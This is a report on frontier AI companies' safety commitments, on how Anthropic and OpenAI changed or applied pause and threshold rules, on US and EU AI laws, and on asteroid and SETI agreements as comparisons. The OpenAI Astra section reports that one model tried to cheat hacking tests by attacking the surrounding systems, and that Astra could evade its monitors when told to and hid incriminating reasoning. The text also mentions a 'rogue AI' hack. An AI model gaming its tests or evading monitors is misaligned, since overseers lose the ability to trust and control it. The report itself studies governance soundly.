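Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It must then delay as necessary until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument. It must then delay until it is doing at least as well as they are.

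These promises don't cover the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic can now go ahead in that situation without paying anything like the exit fee suggested earlier, though it must explain itself. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors, it must publish its comparison with them, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company, must approve the report.

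Anthropic's old promise also had an exception, though it was in a footnote and the promise was in the first paragraph. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, traced how the exception grew. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version let it do so if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

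Anthropic revised the policy again on April 2 to clarify that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). Every company has that freedom, so the clarification gives outsiders nothing to rely on.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

In the announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out much more ambiguous than it expected, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act when a model came close to one. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organization RAND that called security good enough to stop the most capable states "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could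 have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments from outside the company, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He gave another reason for it, which was that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models.

At the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have needed security against state-backed attackers. Its leaders thought it had a reasonable chance of building models that crossed those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or taking steps with much the same effect. Anyone assessing a model therefore knew that an unfavourable assessment could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities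 or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he didn't want to wait until it did.

Karnofsky also thought the goals had stopped motivating people. The effort to resist jailbreaks had succeeded because it was difficult but possible, and because everyone in the company knew its leaders had publicly promised it. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and he doubted they would have managed it without something like the policy. The next level seemed so remote that staff could only gamble on long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope. He compared this to a runner, who will go faster trying to beat a personal best than trying to beat the world record.

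Finally, he doubted that a pause by Anthropic alone would do much good. The company would probably have to pause when it could not show whether its model was safe or dangerous, and he expected governments and competitors to dismiss the pause as a false alarm.

### The case against the change

Zvi Mowshowitz's central complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is about trust, because Anthropic abandoned commitments that included one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Other critics said that people had relied on that promise, some of them in deciding where to work. One recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. He argued that if Anthropic could change the policy whenever its leaders thought a pause unwise, it had never committed to pausing.

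Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. He said he had always expected the first policy to change a great deal, and that a voluntary pause by one company had never been one of his main aims. His writing from before he joined Anthropic supports the second claim, since it treats the commitments mainly as a route to regulation and allows for exceptions. But the employees who spoke of the mast were describing the policy Anthropic had published, and their reading of it was natural.

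Karnofsky's point about pressure is credible, because he was close to the decisions and had little reason to invent it, but it doesn't follow that removing the consequence was the right remedy. Anthropic could have kept the consequence and let an outside evaluator decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The evaluator would have felt much less pressure to say that it hadn't. This wouldn't have answered Karnofsky's objection that the required security was out of reach, but Anthropic could have addressed that separately by promising a shorter or narrower pause.

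Version 3.0 provides for some outside judgement. When the conditions for a full review apply, reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic get a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But Anthropic's officers or overseers decide whether the removed evidence is important enough to require a review. Version 3.2, in April, improved on this by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request reviews and approve the reviewers. The reviewers can criticize a decision to go ahead but cannot stop it.

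Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at the research organization GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They thought it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, and they valued the new reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They worried mainly that Anthropic was now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

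Honesty is an advantage, but nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise, because it changed the policy before the promise came due. That might have happened soon. On February 10, two weeks before the change, Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, which was then its first threshold for automated research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to treat the threshold as crossed if it could not rule this out. Crossing it would have required little more of Anthropic, which already had the necessary security and was publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, but the threshold Karnofsky feared was the next one.

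The change also affects how much weight to give comparisons of companies' written policies, such as the scores from Stelling and colleagues. A company can get credit for a demanding promise for years, then withdraw it as the threshold approaches, so a score is more informative alongside a record of what the company has amended and when.

### Claude Mythos Preview and a danger without a threshold

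When Claude Mythos Preview showed unusual cyberattack abilities in April 2026, Anthropic had no threshold for them. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had listed cyberattack as an ability it would investigate, and had raised the possibility of releasing such models in phases or on different terms for different users. It removed both provisions from version 3.0. Williams and Freund suggested that the company may have come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

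Anthropic offered the model to selected defenders first, which closely resembles the phased release in the older policy, but no rule required it to do so. Anthropic deserves some credit for restricting a model it was free to sell. The weakness of a voluntary restriction is that nobody has said in advance what would end it. Because the policy had no threshold for cyberattack, it set no standard for the safeguards a general release would need, and outsiders could not tell whether a later release was premature.

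### Astra and the order to halt

OpenAI did have a rule for this danger, and it was much blunter. Its 2025 framework specified detailed controls for models at the High level in cybersecurity but none yet for Critical. Instead, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

When OpenAI announced on August 7 that Astra might be Critical, it paused only work that fell short of its new security requirements. OpenAI said these included isolated test environments, encryption of the weights and tighter limits on network access. By August 18, according to OpenAI, some of Astra's training and testing met the requirements, but a significant number of other tasks were still paused.

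Whether this complied with the framework depends on when the rule began to apply. If it applied from the first serious suspicion, as it would have under Anthropic's 2025 policy, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until the new standard was ready. If it applied only once OpenAI was sure, the company did more than it had to, because it began restricting work more than three weeks early. By the time OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1, the new controls were largely in place and little was left to halt, so the full halt it had promised never happened.

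The evidence for the rating was strong. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen the answers in its training data, so the company built another test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In a separate assessment led by experts, it worked out how to take control of a computer when the user's browser opened a single file.

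OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after the rating and 27 days after the first announcement. It said it had delayed parts of the development and release but gave no original release date, so outsiders can't work out how long the delay was. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

The case for release rested partly on Astra's behaviour. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left them an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also relied on monitoring, which includes reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but this safeguard had become weaker in the model that most needed it. On the day of the release, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating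 information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes escape the company's monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI had no sign that Astra did this without being told to.

OpenAI did not need outside approval for any of this. Under its framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees those leaders.

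OpenAI's biggest holds appear to have been decisions it made at the time rather than in advance, in response to an accident and a general sense that its models were improving faster than its controls. Besides the two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident, it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, by which time it had raised the safety and security standards for the systems where such runs take place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

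One result of that period is a small response protocol at OpenAI. If the company's monitors detect that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Those teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule makes stopping the default, sets a deadline and leaves little room to argue about what it means, none of which is true of OpenAI's rule for whole models.

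OpenAI also began to change its framework while using it. On August 18, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework now that models were reaching its highest thresholds. OpenAI's steps by then were stricter than its earlier practice, so the new version may well be stricter too. But during the rewrite, outsiders can't be sure which rule the company is following.

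In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical too. The order to halt had less force this time, because it lasts only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, and the company had already designed safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. Critical is also the highest cybersecurity level in the 2025 framework, so a later model that is far more dangerous than these two would not cross another threshold.

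### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

On November 10, 2026, five days after METR's assessment came out, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It made the statement in an amended filing for its planned share sale. Anthropic based the statement on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed in current models.

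This was by far the most serious of Anthropic's thresholds to be met, and Anthropic had to stop very little. The response planned in version 3.0 of its policy consisted of ambitious security projects, complete records of its AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, better internal testing for jailbreaks, and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. It said in the same policy that it could not by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

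Williams and Freund pointed out that Anthropic had previously defined the higher of its two thresholds for automated research the same way as the new one. Under version 2.2 of the old policy, a model that crossed that threshold would have needed at least security against state-backed attackers. Anthropic had promised to work out the required safeguards before training or deploying such a model. Less than nine months after dropping its promise to pause, the company said it had met the threshold where that promise would probably have mattered most.

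If version 2.2 had still been in force, Anthropic would have had to pause, use the exception in the footnote, or argue that no existing model had crossed the line. It could have argued this because its statement was about expected progress. Karnofsky worried that the old policy would encourage this kind of argument.

The episode partly tests his theory. Once the consequences were lighter, Anthropic admitted that it had met the threshold, as he would have predicted. But lighter consequences had not made it fully open, since its public report in August left out how close its private estimate was to the threshold. METR's assessment came between that report and the admission, and a company selling shares has strong legal reasons not to mislead investors. Either may have done as much as the new policy to prompt the admission.

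OpenAI's Critical threshold for automated research is much higher than Anthropic's. It requires either an AI research agent better than any human scientist, or several months in which the company makes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Crossing it triggers the same order to halt as in cybersecurity. OpenAI requires a much stronger response than Anthropic does, but its warning comes later and may be too late, when AI progress is already five times as fast.

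### The statement against Anthropic and the training delay

On November 18, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It criticized Anthropic for warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited the promises Anthropic had dropped in February. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, along with people who want AI development to go faster. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. Such a mixed group can't have agreed on what Anthropic should do instead, but the statement shows that breaking a voluntary promise harms a company's reputation, even if the harm comes nine months later.

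Twelve days later, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

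The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. If the aim was to give society more time, the delay achieved almost nothing by that estimate. The small effect is not surprising, because the company delayed only one stage of its work while its other research and its competitors carried on.

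The pause may have achieved more inside the company. A model is easier to protect if security is in place before training begins, so six weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if it barely delays the model. But Amodei announced a month for resuming training without naming a test that Anthropic must pass first. In January, outsiders will have trouble telling whether training has resumed because the protections are ready or because the six weeks are over. The 14-day wait is a smaller step, but it comes closer to a precommitment because it applies to every new frontier model, whatever the tests find.

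### Rules and fresh decisions

| Action | What the company had already promised | Rule or fresh decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | To treat a model as over the threshold if it could not show otherwise | Rule |
| Limited access to Claude Mythos Preview | Nothing specific to cyberattack | Fresh decision |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | No pause tied to a capability threshold that it had found a model to cross | Fresh decision after an incident |
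| Restrictions on work with Astra | To halt development at Critical until it had specified safeguards | Rule, applied early but only in part |
| Anthropic's statement about automated research | To report on whether it had crossed its thresholds | Partly a rule, with outside pressure |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Nothing that clearly required it | Fresh decision |

The companies followed their rules most closely when the rules required safeguards they could build in time. Their longest pauses in training were voluntary and came when no published threshold clearly required one. This is evidence that companies will sometimes slow down without being forced to. A decision made when a danger appears can also be wiser than a rule written in advance, because the people making it know what the danger is.

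But nobody could have relied on these decisions beforehand. A competitor deciding whether to hold back could not have predicted that Anthropic would delay training in November, and can't predict whether it will do so again. The delays also depended on who was in charge and how much money the company could afford to lose that month.

The dates of the amendments are more worrying than the holds. Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before it first had to meet it, and dropped its promise to pause two weeks after saying it was struggling to rule out that a threshold had been crossed. OpenAI was rewriting its framework within two weeks of first invoking the highest level. Each change had a respectable explanation, and OpenAI's may turn out to be an improvement. A waiting period before a company can loosen its rules would have blocked both of Anthropic's changes on the dates it made them,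 but still let OpenAI tighten its rules.

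## Legal duties and penalties

An astronomer who ignores the First Protocol breaks no law. California can now fine a large AI company that ignores its own published safety policy, and New York will be able to do the same from January 2027. But the fines are small, and a company can often avoid them by rewriting the policy first.

### Why the astronomers have no treaty

*On the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)* (2020), by the legal scholar Richard Bilder, considers whether governments should make the astronomers' rules binding. Bilder called both protocols "at best, soft law" because states are not parties to them and nobody can enforce them. The Outer Space Treaty protects freedom of scientific investigation, but no binding agreement specifically covers searching for or contacting aliens.

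Bilder thought it was too early for a treaty, though he saw some reasons for one. Breakthrough Listen and China's giant FAST telescope had made a detection more likely, contact could affect every country, and the astronomers had already done much of the drafting. But contact was a remote prospect that mainly concerned the few countries doing SETI, and the UN had more urgent work. If only a few states ratified a treaty, the existing protocols might also lose authority.

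The Moon Agreement of 1979 shows that a treaty can achieve little without the main space powers. As Gertz pointed out, it requires states to inform the UN, the public and scientists promptly if they find any sign of organic life, but the United States, Russia and China never ratified it. Gertz also read it as covering only discoveries within the solar system.

Bilder preferred a declaration by the UN General Assembly. It could endorse the protocols, set up a way to monitor SETI and METI, and give national legislatures a basis for laws. Governments accept declarations more readily than treaties because declarations aren't binding, and some later lead to treaties. A declaration would be most useful for the rule on replies, because astronomers can't arrange the consultations between governments that their own rule requires.

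He expected responsible professionals to follow the protocols in most cases, though he allowed that strong pressure from a government might stop them. That seems right for astronomers who depend on one another to confirm a signal and on observatories for telescope time, but less so for junior staff or people outside the profession. Gertz imagined an overexcited undergraduate intern who had never heard of the First Protocol posting the news online.

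### Telescopes, licences and criminal law

Gertz wanted governments to regulate replies and METI at every level. He argued that the Outer Space Treaty already prohibits METI, because it calls for international consultations before any experiment that could harm the Earth. But he conceded that the treaty does not explicitly cover transmissions from the ground, and no government has applied it this way. The treaty also has no penalties. In 2007, China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile and scattered thousands of pieces of debris. Other countries condemned the test but did not punish China. Opponents of METI could sue, but Gertz warned that US courts might not let private citizens enforce the treaty.

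He therefore proposed an amendment to ban deliberate signals stronger than those of a television tower. He also proposed national laws with criminal penalties. He thought it inconceivable that scientists would go to jail, because the director and staff of a transmitting facility would refuse to help with a crime. The penalties would mainly deter the people whose help a sender needs, much as the draft Second Protocol relied on states to withhold cooperation.

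Government agencies could achieve much of the same effect without a treaty or a new criminal law. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission could ban METI transmissions, and the National Science Foundation could keep METI out of the facilities it manages. Only a handful of countries have the necessary transmitters, so Gertz thought an agreement among them might be enough. These rules would be easier to adopt and to repeal than a treaty, and they would fail if one capable facility stayed open to senders.

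Governments have less power over SETI through funding because private donors pay for most of it. Donors could require grant recipients to follow the First Protocol, and observatories could require the same of astronomers who use their telescopes. The observatories' requirement would also cover astronomers who found a signal while looking for something else, which Garrett thinks is the most likely way to make a discovery. Astronomers who broke the rules might lose access to the telescope, which would be a serious penalty for them.

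### Who the AI laws cover and what they require

California passed the first American law on frontier AI in September 2025. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework on ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its models' weights and the risks from using its models internally. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

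New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, then softened it to resemble California's law. The original version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The maximums are now $1 million and $3 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on March 27, 2026. It lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with a similar law that also requires a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

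The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further in telling companies what to do about the danger itself. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. They can demonstrate compliance by signing the code of practice. Stelling and colleagues noted that signatories give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

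| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
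| Framework and model reports | To the AI Office under the code, with public summaries where necessary | Public | Public | Public |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
| Must the company follow its own framework? | Yes, if it signs the code | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
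| Who enforces the law | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

There has been very little enforcement to judge these laws by. The New York and Illinois laws have yet to take effect, and under the EU's timetable the Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, was still offering advice in November on which companies the state should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

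### What the reporting rules miss

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident, as *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. Under SB 53, a reportable incident usually involves death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An AI system could therefore break into another company's computers without creating any duty to report.

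OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the incident, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

Even under a broader definition of an incident, companies would report only after something had gone wrong. Neither California nor New York requires a company to say promptly that a model has crossed a threshold. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after first announcing that the model might be Critical. Another company could withhold such a finding for as long, and the state might not learn of it until the model was on sale.

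New York's version of this duty is slightly stricter. A company in California may choose a different reasonable schedule for its summaries if it informs the state, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the state's agreement. New York also starts the 72 hours for reporting an incident when a company learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its official conclusion, as it could under a rule like Anthropic's, which counts from the company's determination.

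### How large the fines are

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. California's would be $1 million per violation, or 0.002% of revenue, but the law doesn't explain how to count violations. If a company saved $20 million by breaking its policy and had a 50% chance of getting caught, the earlier formula would require a penalty of more than $40 million.

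California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, a bill with much larger penalties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If the computing had cost $1 billion, the first fine could have reached $100 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the toughest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

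A lawsuit by the attorney general would probably hurt a company more than the fine, because it could embarrass the company and make internal documents public. But Anthropic and OpenAI have already had plenty of bad publicity without stopping work on new models, so states shouldn't rely on embarrassment alone.

### Federal drafts and the future of the state laws

The US government has so far relied mostly on voluntary cooperation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes President Trump's executive order of early June 2026 as focused on voluntary preclearance, in which developers can submit a model for government review before releasing it but break no rule if they don't.

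The order prompted proposals to go further. OpenAI wanted mandatory tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models. Under its proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a release. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

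The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. So would OpenAI's plan and, for three years, a House draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One national standard would be easier for companies to follow, and a power to block releases would be much stronger than anything the states have.

Khan warned that Congress could override state laws before CAISI had the staff and methods to replace them. There is still no agreed way to measure some of the risks that OpenAI's plan covers, such as AI that improves itself. Congress could avoid a gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is working.

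### Rewriting the policy

The duty to follow one's own framework is the closest thing in these laws to an enforceable precommitment, but the company can still amend the framework. In California, New York and Illinois, a company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. None of the three states forbids the company to weaken its framework, imposes a waiting period or requires anyone's approval. A company could apparently loosen a rule, release a model the next day and publish its justification four weeks later.

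The states put some limits on how a company can change its framework. It can't remove its thresholds altogether, because the framework has to cover them. It remains liable for any promise it broke before the change, and it may not give a materially misleading reason for the change. But in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it published the new policy and its reasons straight away, which is all SB 53 requires after a change.

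The promise to pause may not have been legally binding. Anthropic had published a compliance framework for SB 53 that was separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The law defines a framework broadly enough that a court might count both documents, but a court might also count only the one written to comply with the law. In that case, companies could make ambitious promises in a separate policy and only modest ones in the compliance framework.

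The EU's rules are harder to escape in this way. The code's criteria for a framework come from outside the company, and the Act's duty to reduce systemic risks applies whatever the framework contains. The Commission could therefore object to a policy that had become too weak, even if the company followed it fully. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the three state laws together move American regulation toward something comparable to the EU's Act. That is true of the paperwork, but the states still let the company decide what level of safety is sufficient.

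Vague promises are also hard to enforce. Stelling and colleagues noted that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53, and found that many companies qualify important commitments with phrases like "as appropriate". OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model is unusually firm, but a court would still have to decide when the duty began. Fining companies for breaking precise promises may also encourage them to write vaguer ones. A state could counter this by requiring every framework to specify, for example, who decides that a model has crossed a threshold and what stops when that happens.

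### Whistleblowers and outside auditors

SB 53 gives the state no regular way to check whether a company is following its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

The law bars a company from punishing a protected employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If the employee sues over a punishment such as dismissal and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must update the employee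 every month and directors every quarter on what the company has done about the report.

But this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the group. An engineer who came across an alarming test result while working on another product would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53's new protections also don't cover disclosures to journalists. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), while in Illinois protected employees can also use a state hotline.

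Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law. The auditor must explain any failures, and the company must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes a similar requirement for annual audits, delayed to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left it out.

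An audit would make it much harder for a company to ignore its own rules unnoticed. But Khan pointed out that under OpenAI's proposal for similar federal audits, an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can't tell whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. Khan suggested giving a regulator a confidential, unredacted copy and having someone rule on disputes over redactions. Khan also thought the government might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new private industry, because the United States has only about five frontier developers. Illinois screens auditors for conflicts of interest, but the company still chooses and pays them.

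### False statements and liability to investors

California and New York prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They also prohibit large developers from misleading the public about whether they are following their frameworks. Both states exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's August 2026 statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research would probably qualify, because it matched the company's private central estimate.

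A company that sells shares to the public could face a much larger penalty. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the offering document contains an important false statement or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If a company sold $10 billion of shares and a false safety claim later caused them to lose 5% of their value, investors could seek around $500 million, which is 500 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

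This gives a company like Anthropic a strong reason to describe its thresholds accurately. Its November statement was about expected progress, and US law protects many honest forecasts by listed companies, but that protection does not cover initial public offerings. However, investors can recover only their own losses, and a company that truthfully told them it had built a dangerous model would owe them nothing. Securities law can therefore help get a finding disclosed, but it does not make the company act on it.

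### Whether penalties discourage honest testing

A company that faces a fine when its tests go badly may test less, or try less hard to draw out a model's full ability. Karnofsky described similar pressure at Anthropic when an unfavourable result meant a pause.

For example, suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a company that finds the danger has to spend 10 on safeguards. Thorough testing then has an expected cost of 2, plus the cost of the tests. A law that also fined the company 5 for having a dangerous model would raise the expected cost to 3, giving the company more reason not to test. If the law fined only concealment, the expected cost would stay at 2 for a company that tested and reported honestly.

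The American laws mostly take the second approach. California can fine a company that fails to report an incident, makes a misleading statement or violates its own framework, but it doesn't fine a company just for discovering that a model is dangerous. The state must also limit access to reports about internal use and exempt them from public-records requests, so a company can tell the state about a problem without telling its rivals.

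But a company that never runs the test still saves 2 and has nothing to conceal, so the law also has to require good testing. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess their models and publish a summary of the results, but it sets no standard for how hard testers must try. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires companies to evaluate models using methods that reflect the state of the art, which gives regulators grounds to challenge a careless test.

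California's protection for reports is also limited to confidentiality. Officials may share an incident report with other parts of government, and nothing in SB 53 stops the attorney general from using it to sue the company that sent it. A state could encourage earlier reports by promising not to fine a company for a first breach that it reported promptly and corrected. The promise should not cover false statements or repeated breaches. Otherwise, a company could treat reporting as permission to keep breaking the rules.

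## What governments have agreed in advance for other rare dangers

The International Academy of Astronautics asked 63 governments to take up its rules on sending messages to aliens, and none did. Yet governments have agreed in advance on how to warn one another about asteroids, nuclear accidents and outbreaks of disease.

### The approach to the United Nations

Only member governments can introduce a subject in the UN's space committee, so in September 1996 the Academy sent its draft Second Protocol to every state on the committee. The Academy's president, George Mueller, asked each foreign minister to consider introducing it.

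A year later Michaud reported that some governments had expressed interest but none had agreed to propose the subject. Apparently, he wrote, each one "would prefer that another government go first". Their reluctance is understandable, because the first government would have put in time and perhaps risked embarrassment for a benefit that every country would share. The International Academy of Astronautics had already thought UN bodies were unlikely to pay much attention to SETI before a confirmed detection.

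The SETI committee tried again after a congress in Amsterdam, where it decided to seek official recognition of both protocols. Ernst Fasan, who chaired its subcommittee on communication with alien intelligence, described the attempt in the International Academy of Astronautics' *2000 Chairman's Report* (2000). After taking advice from two members who knew the UN well, the Academy asked only that the space committee briefly mention its presentation in a report and give the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs a copy of the position paper for possible later use.

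Jill Tarter gave the presentation in Vienna on June 8, 2000, and the Czech representative supported the request. The committee agreed that the office should keep a copy of the paper "on file for review", according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2000). The report also records a view that the subject deserved serious consideration in the committee's future work, though not necessarily immediate action.

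The committee granted both parts of the request, and Fasan told his colleagues, "We succeeded!" But the astronomers had set out to win recognition for their protocols, and the committee endorsed neither protocol and scheduled no further work.

A government sponsor might not have changed this. At the same session, someone complained that the committee's legal subcommittee had failed to agree on any new item for its next meeting. Several governments wanted to discuss a comprehensive convention on space law, and others doubted that one was needed. Messages to aliens would have had to compete with subjects that governments already supported.

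### Asteroids and the 1% threshold

Thirteen years later the same committee endorsed a plan for asteroids. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) connects the observatories and orbit specialists that track asteroids. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies to plan missions that could study or deflect one. According to SMPAG, a working group recommended in February 2013 that it be set up, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it that December. Neither group can give orders to a government. The Outer Space Institute describes SMPAG as an advisory group outside the UN that makes non-binding decisions by consensus.

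In 2017 SMPAG's members agreed on when each kind of response should begin. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* gives three sets of conditions:

| Response | Chance of impact | Size of object | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | No limit |
| Authorities begin planning on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
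| SMPAG begins planning missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

The 1% figure is a compromise between alarming people unnecessarily and warning them too late. SMPAG also thought that governments and the public would understand it. The minimum size for planning on the ground is low because the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013 injured more than 1,500 people, though it was only about 20 metres across.

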